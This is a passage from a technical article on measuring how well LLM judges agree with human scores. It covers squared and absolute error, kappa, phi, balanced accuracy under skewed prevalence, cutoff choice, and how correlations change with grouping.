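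The correlation also shows how much of that error a linear rescaling of the judge's scores could remove. The lowest ratio of RMSE to standard deviation that rescaling can achieve is √(1 − r²), which here is 0.59. The judge's ratio was already close to that, so most of its remaining error was due to mistakes in telling good applications from bad ones.

Qiao and colleagues describe a ratio near 1 as an error comparable in size to the standard deviation. A judge with that ratio is no better than always guessing the mean human score. (Qiao and colleagues divide by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation, so with 30 problems this constant guess gets a ratio of 0.98.) If a judge is unbiased and its scores vary as much as the human scores, its MSE is 2(1 − r) times the variance, where r is its correlation with the human scores. It therefore needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat the constant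 guess.

Normalising doesn't change the order of judges tested on the same golden set, so A still comes out ahead of B. But if a new golden set has half the spread and the judge's errors stay the same size, the normalised MSE quadruples while the raw MSE stays the same. A team that tracks one judge over time therefore needs the raw figure as well.

### The floor set by noisy labels

Some of a judge's measured error comes from the annotators. Suppose that each human score consists of the average that many annotators would give the response, plus random noise that is unrelated to the judge's errors. Then, on average,

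MSE against the labels = MSE against the many-annotator average + variance of the noise

*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves this for forecasts, where the noise is the part of the future that nobody could have predicted. For judges, it means that even a perfect judge would have an expected MSE equal to the noise variance. To estimate that variance, a team can have two people score the same responses independently and take half the average squared difference between their scores.

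If the labels in the example have a reliability of 0.80, their variance of 0.75 includes 0.15 of noise, and so does Judge C's MSE of 0.40. No judge can avoid this noise. It adds the same amount to every judge's expected MSE, so it doesn't change which judge has the lowest, but it does limit how much a judge can improve.

A judge that can give only whole numbers may be unable to reach the lowest possible expected MSE. If four in five annotators would give a response a 5 and the fifth would give it a 4, the ideal score is 4.8, with an expected MSE of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a score of 5. Well-chosen intermediate scores therefore improve a judge's MSE, whereas fine distinctions among responses that people scored equally reduce its Spearman correlation.

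Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, take noise out of both the error and the spread. Their measure is the proportional reduction in mean squared error:

PRMSE = 1 − (MSE against the true score) / (variance of the true scores)

The true score has to be estimated, which requires more than one human score. A perfect judge gets 1, and a judge that gives every answer the mean true score gets 0. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work on short answers in which a language model got −0.62. Judge C gets 0.59 with the noise assumed above, or 0.47 if we treat the labels as exact.

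They used the measure to test four language models on 822 pupils' responses from Massachusetts school tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a larger RMSE in science (0.777) than in mathematics (0.708), but also a higher PRMSE (0.855 against 0.756). This is probably because the science scores varied more, since most mathematics questions used a scale from 0 to 4 and the science questions used various scales.

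PRMSE is probably not robust to skewed labels, because it still divides by the variance of the true scores, although Tian and colleagues list robustness to the distribution of scores as an advantage. If the true scores had half the standard deviation and Judge C's errors stayed the same size, its PRMSE would fall from 0.59 to about −0.66. Like correlation, PRMSE can also overrate a judge that makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

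### Mean absolute error

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors without squaring:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |j − h|

Mean absolute error (MAE) is easy to read because it is in points on the scale, and a few large errors can't dominate it. This resistance to large errors is a weakness on skewed labels. Judge A, the constant judge, comes first with an MAE of 0.37, ahead of Judge C at 0.40 and Judge B at 0.98.

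The best constant guess for MAE is the median human score. Raising a guess slightly moves it closer to every score above it and further from every score below it, so raising the guess lowers MAE only while more than half the scores are above it. When more than half of the labels are 5s, the median is 5, and Judge A has the lowest MAE of any constant judge. Its four-point error on one of the worst responses counts as 4 under MAE and 16 under MSE.

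MAE is still useful alongside MSE. On a whole-number scale, the two are equal if every error is one point, and MSE is higher if some errors are larger. In Tian and colleagues' mathematics results, GPT-5 had an MAE of 0.168 and an RMSE of 0.428, which corresponds to an MSE of 0.183. Together with the reported shares of exact and near matches among 273 answers, these figures are consistent with 42 errors of one point and two of two points.

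### Averaging within each score level

Another remedy is to compute the MSE separately for the responses at each human score and then average the results, giving each score level equal weight.

| Human score | Number of responses | MSE of Judge A | MSE of Judge B | MSE of Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
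| **Average of the five levels** | | **6.0** | **0.8** | **0.1** |

A and B have changed places, and A is now far behind. These are the values that ordinary MSE would give on a golden set with equally many responses at each score, provided the judges behaved the same way at each level. The best constant guess is now 3, with an average of 2.0, so B and C both beat it easily. (Averaging by prompt would have no such effect, since ordinary MSE is already an average over single responses.)

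The method is common where labels are uneven. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019), which reports on a contest to rate the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale, averages absolute error by level because its data were imbalanced. *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (2019), on the next year's contest, describes the measure as an extension of average recall, which for two classes is balanced accuracy. With only two levels, scored 0 and 1, the averaged error equals one minus balanced accuracy. *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction in tabletop RPG game design* (2026) also averages by level, because its dataset has many weak monsters and few strong ones, but it takes the square root within each level before averaging. For Judge A that gives 2.0, whereas taking the square root after averaging gives 2.45 (the root of 6.0), so a report should include the formula.

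The drawback, as with Calderon and colleagues' weights, is that very few responses determine the result. Each of the two responses with a human score of 1 carries 10% of the total weight, forty times as much as a response with a 5. If Judge C had scored just one of them 3 instead of 1, its average would have risen from 0.1 to 0.5, but its ordinary MSE only from 0.40 to 0.44. Calderon and colleagues' formula gives these 100 responses an adjusted sample size of about 22.

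Label mistakes do even more damage. Suppose an annotator gave a 1 to a response that deserved a 5. A judge that scored every response correctly would have a squared error of 16 on that response, which would raise the average for level 1 to 8 and the overall average to 1.6. That judge would now look worse than Judge B. Such mistakes are a particular danger in skewed sets, because when most responses are good, a small rate of mistakes among them can fill much of the lowest level.

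Having a second person check the labels in the rarest levels is therefore worthwhile. A team can also merge sparse levels, for instance by treating scores of 1 and 2 as one group of five responses. Another option is to report the error on the rarer scores separately, as the jailbreak benchmark StrongREJECT does for responses that people scored above zero. If a team drops an empty level, the average can't be compared with one from a set that has all five levels.

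### Equal steps on the scale

Squared error treats the step from 5 to 4 as equal to the step from 2 to 1, but people may not use the scale that way. A response might get a 4 for a trivial flaw, a 2 for being useless and a 1 for being dangerous.

*An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues, 2020) argues that a measure for ordered categories shouldn't change when we renumber the categories but keep their order. Spearman correlation passes this test, but MSE and MAE fail it, even when averaged by level. In the running example, if we count a 4 as 4.5 and leave the other scores alone, Judge A's MSE falls from 0.89 to 0.82 and Judge B's from 0.98 to 0.51. Judge B now has the lower error, although neither judge's verdicts have changed.

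Amigó and colleagues propose a measure that bases the distance between two categories on the share of items that lie between them. In their example from paper reviewing, "weak accept" and "weak reject" are far apart if reviewers rarely use anything more extreme. The measure also gives more credit for correct answers in rare categories. On the running example, Judge C scores 0.79, Judge A 0.60 and Judge B 0.46, where 1 is perfect.

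That puts the constant judge ahead of B again. The eighty 5s make the step from 5 to 4 very long, just as they do in Spearman correlation, but here B's consistency doesn't help it, because the measure requires matching scores. Deriving the distances from the data is reasonable if annotators gave the 5s carefully, but if they rushed, the distances reflect their haste. A team that knows roughly how much harm each kind of mistake does would do better to choose the distances itself and state them.

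### Measures that combine error and correlation

Quadratic-weighted kappa compares a judge's squared error with the error it would have by chance:

quadratic-weighted kappa = 1 − MSE / (expected MSE if we shuffled the judge's scores among the responses)

*On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (Vaughn and Justice, 2015) derives this form from the usual definition, which uses tables of observed and expected counts. The expected MSE after shuffling is s² + t² + (difference between the means)². Shuffling a constant judge's scores doesn't change the MSE, so Judge A gets 0. Judge B gets 0.58 and Judge C gets 0.75.

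Lin's concordance coefficient, which statisticians use for continuous measurements, gives the same numbers when the variances are calculated by dividing by n. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (2026) explains that the coefficient is the Pearson correlation multiplied by a factor that falls below 1 when the two sets of scores differ in mean or spread. The product is 0.99 × 0.59 for Judge B and 0.84 × 0.90 for Judge C. These factors show that B's problem is its harshness and C's is mostly its ordering.

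Pandit and Schuller prove that a lower MSE does not always mean a higher concordance, and Judges A and B are an example. They also derive the range of concordance possible at a given MSE. For Judge C's MSE of 0.40 on these labels, the range is 0.51 to 0.87. A judge that exaggerates the differences between responses would be at the top of this range, and one that understates them would be at the bottom. Concordance therefore penalizes giving every response nearly the same score, a strategy that MSE rewards on skewed labels.

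Both measures remain sensitive to skew, because they compare the error with the spread of the scores. On a golden set with the same number of items at each score, if Judge B took one point off every score above 1, its kappa would be 0.80 instead of 0.58. Tian and colleagues cite earlier criticism that quadratic-weighted kappa can be low even when observed agreement is high, along with advice to examine the full table of human scores against judge scores.

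Researchers often report kappa with other figures. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) uses it as the main measure and adds MAE, RMSE and signed bias. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, Capozzi and Helbing (2026) checked 40 of GPT-5's verdicts on answers about Swiss companies against human labels. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.721 and a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.702. If both figures come from the same scores, the second factor is 0.97, so GPT-5's scores had nearly the same mean and spread as the human ones, and almost all the disagreement was about which answers were better.

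## Balanced accuracy, kappa and phi when one class is rare

All measures for yes-or-no verdicts combine the four counts in the confusion table (TP, FN, FP and TN), where "positive" still means a bad response. Balanced accuracy averages the true-positive rate (also called recall or sensitivity) and the true-negative rate (specificity). The other common measures use the counts differently:

| Measure | Formula |
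|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) |
| Phi | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN)) |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) |

Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are bad, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate. Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect after shuffling the judge's verdicts among the responses. With p for the prevalence and q for the share of responses that the judge flags,

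chance agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

### One judge at three prevalences

Suppose a judge flags 80% of bad responses and passes 90% of good ones. We run it on three golden sets of 1,000 responses each, which differ only in how many are bad.

| | 50% bad | 10% bad | 1% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP / FN / FP / TN | 400 / 100 / 50 / 450 | 80 / 20 / 90 / 810 | 8 / 2 / 99 / 891 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
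| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Phi | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) report in *Performance metrics in machine learning* that a classifier with the same two rates has a precision of 0.008 and a kappa of 0.014 when prevalence falls to 0.1%.

Balanced accuracy stays at 0.85 because each of its two rates is computed within one class. Accuracy weights the same two rates by class size, so it rises as good responses, which the judge classifies better, become more common. In the last two sets it is still below the 0.90 and 0.99 that a judge would score by flagging nothing.

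Precision falls, and F1 falls with it, because false alarms come from the good responses. Between the first set and the third, correct flags drop from 400 to 8 while false alarms rise from 50 to 99.

Kappa falls because chance agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.76 and then to 0.89. In the third set the judge's accuracy of 0.899 is barely above the 0.885 expected by chance. For phi, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive a formula that separates the judge's two rates from the make-up of the golden set:

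phi = J × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

J is Youden's J, which is 0.70 for this judge. Kappa has a similar form:

kappa = J × 2p(1 − p) / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

As bad responses become rarer, p approaches zero, but q approaches 0.10, because the judge still flags a tenth of the good responses. Both measures therefore shrink toward zero, kappa faster than phi. If prevalence fell from 1% to 0.01%, phi would be almost ten times smaller and kappa more than eighty times smaller.

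*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) checked these patterns over 4,851 combinations of prevalence, true-positive rate and true-negative rate. Balanced accuracy did not depend on prevalence, whereas kappa and phi were lower when either class was very rare, and F1 rose with prevalence. Across all combinations, balanced accuracy, kappa and phi had rank correlations of at least 0.93 with each other, so the choice among them matters mainly when one class is very rare.

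Chicco and colleagues see phi's fall as an advantage. Phi is high only if the judge classifies most bad and most good responses correctly, and most of its flags and most of its passes are correct. Balanced accuracy can reach 0.9 while phi is only 0.2. If a person has to read every flagged response, the low phi is a useful indication of the problem, since 99 of the 107 flags in the third set are false.

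But the warning applies only at the prevalence of the golden set. Chicco and colleagues note that the prevalence in a test set is often arbitrary, and that it may then be best to ignore measures that depend on it. A golden set with deliberately added bad cases is an example. The team can still calculate phi for ordinary traffic with the formula in *Mind your prevalence!*, which needs only the two class rates and the prevalence. Opitz (2024) makes a similar point about precision in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. We can calculate precision at a new prevalence from the class rates, but an old precision isn't enough to recover those rates.

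### Phi and the other correlations

Rao and Callison-Burch explain why phi, Pearson, tie-corrected Spearman and tau-b are all equal on yes-or-no labels. Phi is the Pearson correlation formula applied to zeros and ones. Spearman applies the same formula to ranks. All the good responses share one average rank and all the bad ones share another, so ranking only replaces the zeros and ones with another pair of numbers. Pearson correlation doesn't change when we shift or stretch a scale, so the result is the same.

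We compute tau-b by counting pairs of responses. A pair is concordant if the judge and people both call one response bad and both call the other good, so there are TP × TN concordant pairs. There are FP × FN discordant pairs, in which the judge and people label the two responses in opposite ways. People give the two responses different labels in (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) pairs, and the judge does so in (TP + FP) × (TN + FN). Putting these counts into the formula for tau-b gives phi.

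Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations of 0.69 on the same yes-or-no labels are therefore one piece of evidence, not three. Rao and Callison-Burch advise reporting at most one of these coefficients.

### Kappa below phi, and the kappa paradox

Kappa and phi both equal J multiplied by a factor. Rao and Callison-Burch show that the ratio of the two is

kappa / phi = 2√(ab) / (a + b), with a = p(1 − q) and b = q(1 − p)

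This ratio is at most 1, and equals 1 only when a = b, that is, when the judge flags as many responses as people do. In the set where 1% of responses are bad, the judge flags 10.7%, and its kappa is about half its phi.

Rao and Callison-Burch use the gap between the two measures as a sign that the judge's positive rate has drifted from the human one. Comparing the two rates directly is simpler and also shows the direction of the drift, which the gap does not. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this for judges that decide whether an answer meets a criterion. It reports accuracy, kappa and how many percentage points the judge's rate of "met" verdicts is above or below the rate in the labels.

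Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 responses, ten of them positive. The judge flags five of those ten and nothing else, so TP = 5, FN = 5, FP = 0 and TN = 90.

| | This judge | A judge that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.69 | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 |

High agreement with a much lower kappa is known as the kappa paradox. Chance agreement here is 0.86, so the judge could exceed it by at most 0.14, and it exceeded it by 0.09. The lower figure is fair because the judge missed half of the bad responses, which also puts balanced accuracy far below 0.95.

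Baygin and colleagues compare two tables that both have an accuracy of 0.85. In one, the classes are nearly equal (TP = 40, FN = 6, FP = 9, TN = 45) and kappa is 0.70. In the other, 85 of 100 items are positive (TP = 80, FN = 5, FP = 10, TN = 5) and kappa is 0.32. They attribute the lower kappa to higher chance agreement and write that it does not indicate worse raters.

Skew explains only about a third of the fall in kappa from 0.70 to 0.32. If the second judge had kept the first judge's two class rates, its kappa would have been 0.57. The rest of the fall comes from the second judge's weakness on the smaller class, which kappa alone can't separate from the effect of skew. Its true-negative rate is just 5/15, and its balanced accuracy is 0.64, compared with 0.85 for the first judge.

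*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of language-model judges, defines "kappa deflation" as raw agreement minus kappa and uses it to measure how far raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to discriminate. The same difficulty affects this measure. For the judge with rates of 0.8 and 0.9, deflation is 0.15 when half the responses are bad and 0.78 when 1% are, although the judge's ability is the same in both cases.

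### How far balanced accuracy is independent of prevalence

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing judges largely because it does not depend on prevalence. As the table of three golden sets shows, this is true of its expected value if the two class rates stay fixed. It isn't true of its precision as an estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the binomial variance of each class rate. Since balanced accuracy is the average of two independent rates, its standard error follows directly:

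standard error = ½ × √(TPR(1 − TPR)/P + TNR(1 − TNR)/N)

TPR and TNR are the true-positive and true-negative rates, and P and N are the numbers of bad and good responses. With 1,000 responses and rates of 0.8 and 0.9:

| Bad responses | Good responses | Standard error of balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.063 |

In the last row, the ten bad responses account for over 99% of the variance, and each of them moves balanced accuracy by 0.05. At a prevalence of 1%, a team would have to label about 32,000 randomly sampled responses to bring the standard error back to 0.011. *Towards computational fluorescence microscopy* (2018), a machine-learning study of tumours, derives a rule of thumb from a worst-case bound. Under this rule, n items count as only 4p(1 − p)n for balanced accuracy, where p is the prevalence, so 1,000 responses count as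 360 at a prevalence of 10% and 40 at 1%.

For the set with ten bad responses, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 0.73 to 0.97. This method is unreliable with so few cases. If the judge caught all ten, for example, the estimated standard error of its true-positive rate would be zero. *Biomarker combination based on the Youden index with and without gold standard* (2024) cites earlier work that found the coverage of such intervals generally unsatisfactory. It instead combines separate Wilson intervals for the two rates, which works better for small samples and gives an interval of 0.69 to 0.92 here. Balanced accuracy is undefined when a sample contains no bad responses, which happens in 37% of random samples of 100 responses at a prevalence of 1%.

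For the judge above, a golden set with 57% bad and 43% good responses gives the lowest standard error, but an even split does nearly as well.

The best split is different if the team wants to use the judge to estimate how common bad responses are. Lee and colleagues correct the judge's raw rate for its errors. Uncertainty about the judge's accuracy on each class contributes to the variance of the corrected rate in proportion to that class's share of the traffic. When 1% of responses are bad, uncertainty about the true-negative rate matters far more, and for this judge nearly 99% of the labels should go to good responses. They suggest starting with about ten labels per class and using the error rates from those labels to decide how to divide the rest.

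Mistakes in the human labels also make balanced accuracy depend on prevalence. Suppose that annotators wrongly mark 1% of good responses as bad, and that the judge flags these at the same 10% rate as other good responses. When half of the responses are bad, measured balanced accuracy stays at 0.85. When 1% are bad, about half of the responses labelled bad are actually good, so the measured true-positive rate drops to 0.45 and balanced accuracy to 0.68.

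### When the bad cases get easier or harder

Sensitivity and specificity can also shift, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) write in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, sensitivity isn't a fixed property of a test because most tests apply a cutoff to something continuous and populations differ in how severe their cases are.

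Both reasons apply to judges. Suppose a judge flags 95% of blatant violations and 65% of subtle ones, and passes 90% of good responses. If 80% of the violations in a golden set are blatant, the judge's true-positive rate is 0.89 and its balanced accuracy is about 0.90. If only 20% are blatant, its true-positive rate falls to 0.71 and its balanced accuracy to about 0.81.

When developers improve a model, they probably remove the blatant failures first, so bad responses become rarer and harder to recognise. Balanced accuracy may then fall along with prevalence, even though its formula doesn't include prevalence. Balanced accuracy may also be higher on ordinary traffic than in validation if a team fills its golden set with prompts chosen to produce borderline cases.

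*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of safety judges varied with the model that had written the responses, even when every pairing of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. One remedy is to measure the two rates separately for different kinds of response. An extension of the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* allows the rates to vary in this way. A team that knows the mix of cases in its traffic can then weight the rates to match, but each split leaves fewer bad cases in each group.

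### Strict and lenient judges

Balanced accuracy can't distinguish a strict judge from a lenient one. Suppose a lenient judge flags 60% of bad responses and passes 90% of good ones, and a strict judge flags 90% and passes 60%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.75. On 1,000 responses of which 100 are bad, they behave very differently:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses missed | 40 | 10 |
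| False alarms | 90 | 360 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Kappa | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Phi | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The strict judge misses 30 fewer bad responses than the lenient judge but raises 270 more false alarms, so the two are equally good only if a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Although balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, it counts a miss as (1 − p)/p times as harmful as a false alarm, where p is the share of responses that are bad. This ratio is 1 when the classes are the same size and 99 when 1% of responses are bad. Kappa and phi are higher for the lenient judge here, but they would be higher for the strict one if most responses were bad.

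*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports on a judge that checked 180 responses for ten elements each. It accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Its balanced accuracy is therefore about 0.95, which is a good result but doesn't show that almost all of its errors are lenient.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports "leniency", the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer, to show the direction of errors. Leniency depends heavily on prevalence. For the judge with rates of 0.8 and 0.9, it is 67% when half the responses are bad, 18% when a tenth are, and 2% when a hundredth are, so the same judge would look lenient on the first set and extremely strict on the last. Reporting the two class rates avoids this problem.

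### Cutting scores at a threshold

Turning graded scores into verdicts requires two cutoffs, one for the human scores and one for the judge's. In the running example, we counted a score of 3 or lower as bad for both. Judge C had a balanced accuracy of 1.00 because its only errors were 4s in place of 5s, which did not cross the cutoff. If we count a 4 as bad too, its balanced accuracy falls to 0.75. Judge B, which scored nearly everything one point too low, then flags every response, so its balanced accuracy falls from 0.94 to 0.50.

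People's scores and the judge's scores can have different cutoffs. If 3 or lower counts as bad for people but only 2 or lower counts as bad for the judge, Judge B's verdicts are all correct. Choosing a separate cutoff for the judge can therefore remove a consistent bias, just as subtracting the average error does for mean squared error.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge cutoff that maximises J on labels separate from the golden set. Baygin and colleagues compared this rule with four others in a simulation that set prevalence at 10% and weighted a miss 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. They chose each cutoff on 2,000 cases and tested it on another 2,000.

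| Rule for the cutoff | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 414 |
| Highest J | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 308 |
| Highest F1 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 474 |
| True-positive rate of at least 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 274 |
| Lowest cost | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 280 |

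The cutoff with the highest F1 was the most expensive. The J rule did better but still flagged too few items, because at this prevalence it weights a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm, not 20 times. A team that can estimate the costs of its errors should use them to set the cutoff.

A cutoff tuned on phi misses a larger share of the bad class when that class is rare. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated two overlapping groups and chose the cutoff with the highest phi at several prevalences, keeping the groups themselves the same. The best cutoff had a true-positive rate of 0.77 at a prevalence of 30%, but only 0.32 at 1%. They conclude that phi, kappa and F1 favour classifiers that ignore the rare class, and they propose modified versions that limit this effect.

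The low rate does make flags more reliable. At 1% prevalence, about 35% of the cases flagged at the new cutoff are truly positive, compared with about 7% at the cutoff from the 30% set. The new cutoff could be the better choice for a team with few reviewers, but it would be a bad one for a team that must not miss dangerous responses.

### More than two classes

With several classes, balanced accuracy is the judge's recall averaged over the classes, where recall is the share of a class's items that the judge labels correctly. Opitz interprets it as the probability of a correct verdict when we pick a class at random and then a random item from that class. A judge that always gives the same label scores 1/k with k classes, so a balanced accuracy of 0.5 is chance level for two classes but well above chance for five.

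Balanced accuracy gives each class the same weight, however small the class is. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 800, 150 and 50 items in three classes, where accuracy is 0.89 and balanced accuracy is 0.69. One item from the smallest class counts as much as 16 from the largest. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) considers balanced accuracy unsuitable under extreme imbalance because the rare class has too much influence on the average. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that rare classes with few or noisy labels can make balanced accuracy volatile, and suggest other weights where equal ones don't match a team's priorities. For two classes, equal influence is usually the purpose of the measure, and the main difficulty is the shortage of rare cases. Equal weights are harder to defend when there are twenty classes and some are trivial.

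The average can also hide uneven performance. Opitz re-examined a 2017 SemEval contest that ranked systems by their average recall in classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One of the two joint winners averaged 68.1%, with recalls of 88%, 51% and 65% in the three classes. The fifth-placed system averaged 66.9%, with recalls of 70%, 64% and 67%, and had the highest plain accuracy of the top eight. For tasks where every class matters, Opitz suggests the geometric mean of the recalls, which penalises a low value more. With only a few classes, reporting all the recalls is better still.

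Balanced accuracy also ignores the order of the classes. If we treat the five scores in the running example as five classes, Judge B gets 0.20, the same as the constant Judge A. Each is right on only one of the five scores, and B gets no credit for being only one point off on the others. For graded scores, averaging the squared error within each score level and then across levels keeps the equal weights and takes the order into account.

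There is often a third class because a judge may answer "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch show that kappa for one set of 100 verdicts is 0.42 if we drop these answers, 0.39 if we count them as negative and 0.37 if we keep them as a separate class. Pearson and Spearman correlation are also generally no longer equal when there are three values.

### Kappa when human labels are the truth

Kappa has advantages over accuracy and F1. A constant judge gets a kappa of 0 on any golden set that contains both classes, and kappa doesn't depend on which class we call positive. In one of Baygin and colleagues' tables, swapping the positive and negative classes changes F1 from 0.73 to 0.98, while kappa stays at 0.71.

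Kappa is also well suited to comparing a judge with human annotators when no one's labels are treated as ground truth. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between people and tested whether each judge's average kappa with people was within one standard deviation of that value. The judges that passed had kappas from 0.781 to 0.816. Skewed labels distort this comparison little if people and judges label the same items, because the skew affects both kappas.

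Collot and colleagues reject kappa for choosing judges. They argue that it measures consistency between two raters, whereas a judge needs to be accurate against the truth, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. The second point is weak, because balanced accuracy also needs a chance baseline, and J corrects for it by setting that baseline to zero. Opitz shows that if we reweight a golden set so that all classes are equally common, kappa becomes

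(balanced accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

which for two classes is exactly J. The two measures therefore differ in how they treat prevalence, not in whether they allow for chance.

The argument about truth is stronger because kappa treats the judge and the human labelers as interchangeable. Swapping the false negatives and false positives leaves it unchanged. In Rao and Callison-Burch's rare-class example, the judge caught five of ten bad responses and raised no false alarms. Another judge might see 100 responses, five of them bad, and catch all five but raise five false alarms. Both judges have a kappa of 0.64 and a phi of 0.69, but their balanced accuracies are 0.75 and 0.97. If the human labels are the truth, missing half of the bad responses is a much more serious failure than wrongly flagging five of 95 good ones.

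*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. It used kappa rather than F1 on the grounds that most verdicts would probably be negative and that kappa is robust to imbalance. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. These values are reasonably comparable because all three judged the same replies.

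However, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across the study's seven criteria. Some of that spread may reflect differences in how rare the behaviours were rather than in how well the judges recognised them. Readers could distinguish the two if they had the true-positive and true-negative rates for each criterion, with the number of cases behind each rate.

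## One pooled figure or an average over instances

A golden set often contains several responses to each prompt, such as one from each model under test. One can compute a measure over the whole set, or compute it within smaller groups and average the results. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, ranked 32 automatic judges using twelve combinations of grouping and correlation coefficient. On SummEval, no two combinations gave the same ranking, and changing the grouping altered the rankings more than changing only the coefficient.

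### Four groupings

Suppose that N systems have each answered the same M prompts. With corr for any correlation coefficient between judge scores and human scores, the four groupings are:

| Grouping | Formula |
|---|---|
| Pooled | corr over all N × M outputs |
| Per-instance average | (1/M) × Σ over prompts of (corr over the N outputs for that prompt) |
| Per-system average | (1/N) × Σ over systems of (corr over the M outputs of that system) |
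| System-level | corr between the N systems' average judge scores and their average human scores |

Papers use similar names for different averages. Gao and colleagues call the per-system average "item level", whereas Deutsch and colleagues call the per-instance average "group-by-item". A validation report should therefore spell out which scores went into each correlation.

### Two prompts with three answers each

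In this invented example, systems X, Y and Z each answer two prompts.

| System | Prompt 1: human | Prompt 1: judge | Prompt 2: human | Prompt 2: judge | Average: human | Average: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The pooled Pearson correlation is 0.82 and the pooled Spearman correlation is 0.64, which many teams would accept. But the correlation within each prompt is −1, and on both prompts the judge gives its highest score to an answer that people scored lowest. The system-level correlation is also −1, because the judge ranks the three systems in reverse. The per-system average is +1, because people and the judge both scored all three systems higher on the first prompt.

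Every score is off by one point, so the MSE is 1 whether we pool the errors or average them by prompt first. The two methods agree when every prompt has the same number of answers, as here. If one prompt had ten answers and an MSE of 0, and another had two answers and an MSE of 3, the pooled MSE would be 0.5 and the per-instance average would be 1.5. If we instead compute the MSE on the system averages in the original example, it falls to 0.67, because the judge's two errors on system Y cancel.

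### The between-instance and within-instance parts

A pooled covariance is the sum of two parts:

pooled covariance = covariance of the prompt averages + average covariance within prompts

(With unequal numbers of answers, each prompt counts in proportion to its number.) In the example, this is 2.00 = 2.22 − 0.22. To get a correlation, we divide by the standard deviations. With B for the share of the variance in the human scores that lies between prompts, and B′ for the same share in the judge's scores,

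pooled correlation = between × √(B × B′) + within × √((1 − B)(1 − B′))

Here "between" is the correlation of the prompt averages, and "within" is the correlation after subtracting each prompt's average from its scores. In the example, the shares are 93% and 89%, so the perfect agreement between prompts contributes +0.91 and the perfect disagreement within them contributes only −0.09.

*Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (Tu, Li and Shepherd, 2024) gives this formula for Pearson correlation and shows that a similar one holds approximately for Spearman. In the example, ranking brings the two prompts closer together, which reduces both shares to 82%. The disagreement within prompts then gets more weight, which makes the pooled Spearman correlation lower than the Pearson.

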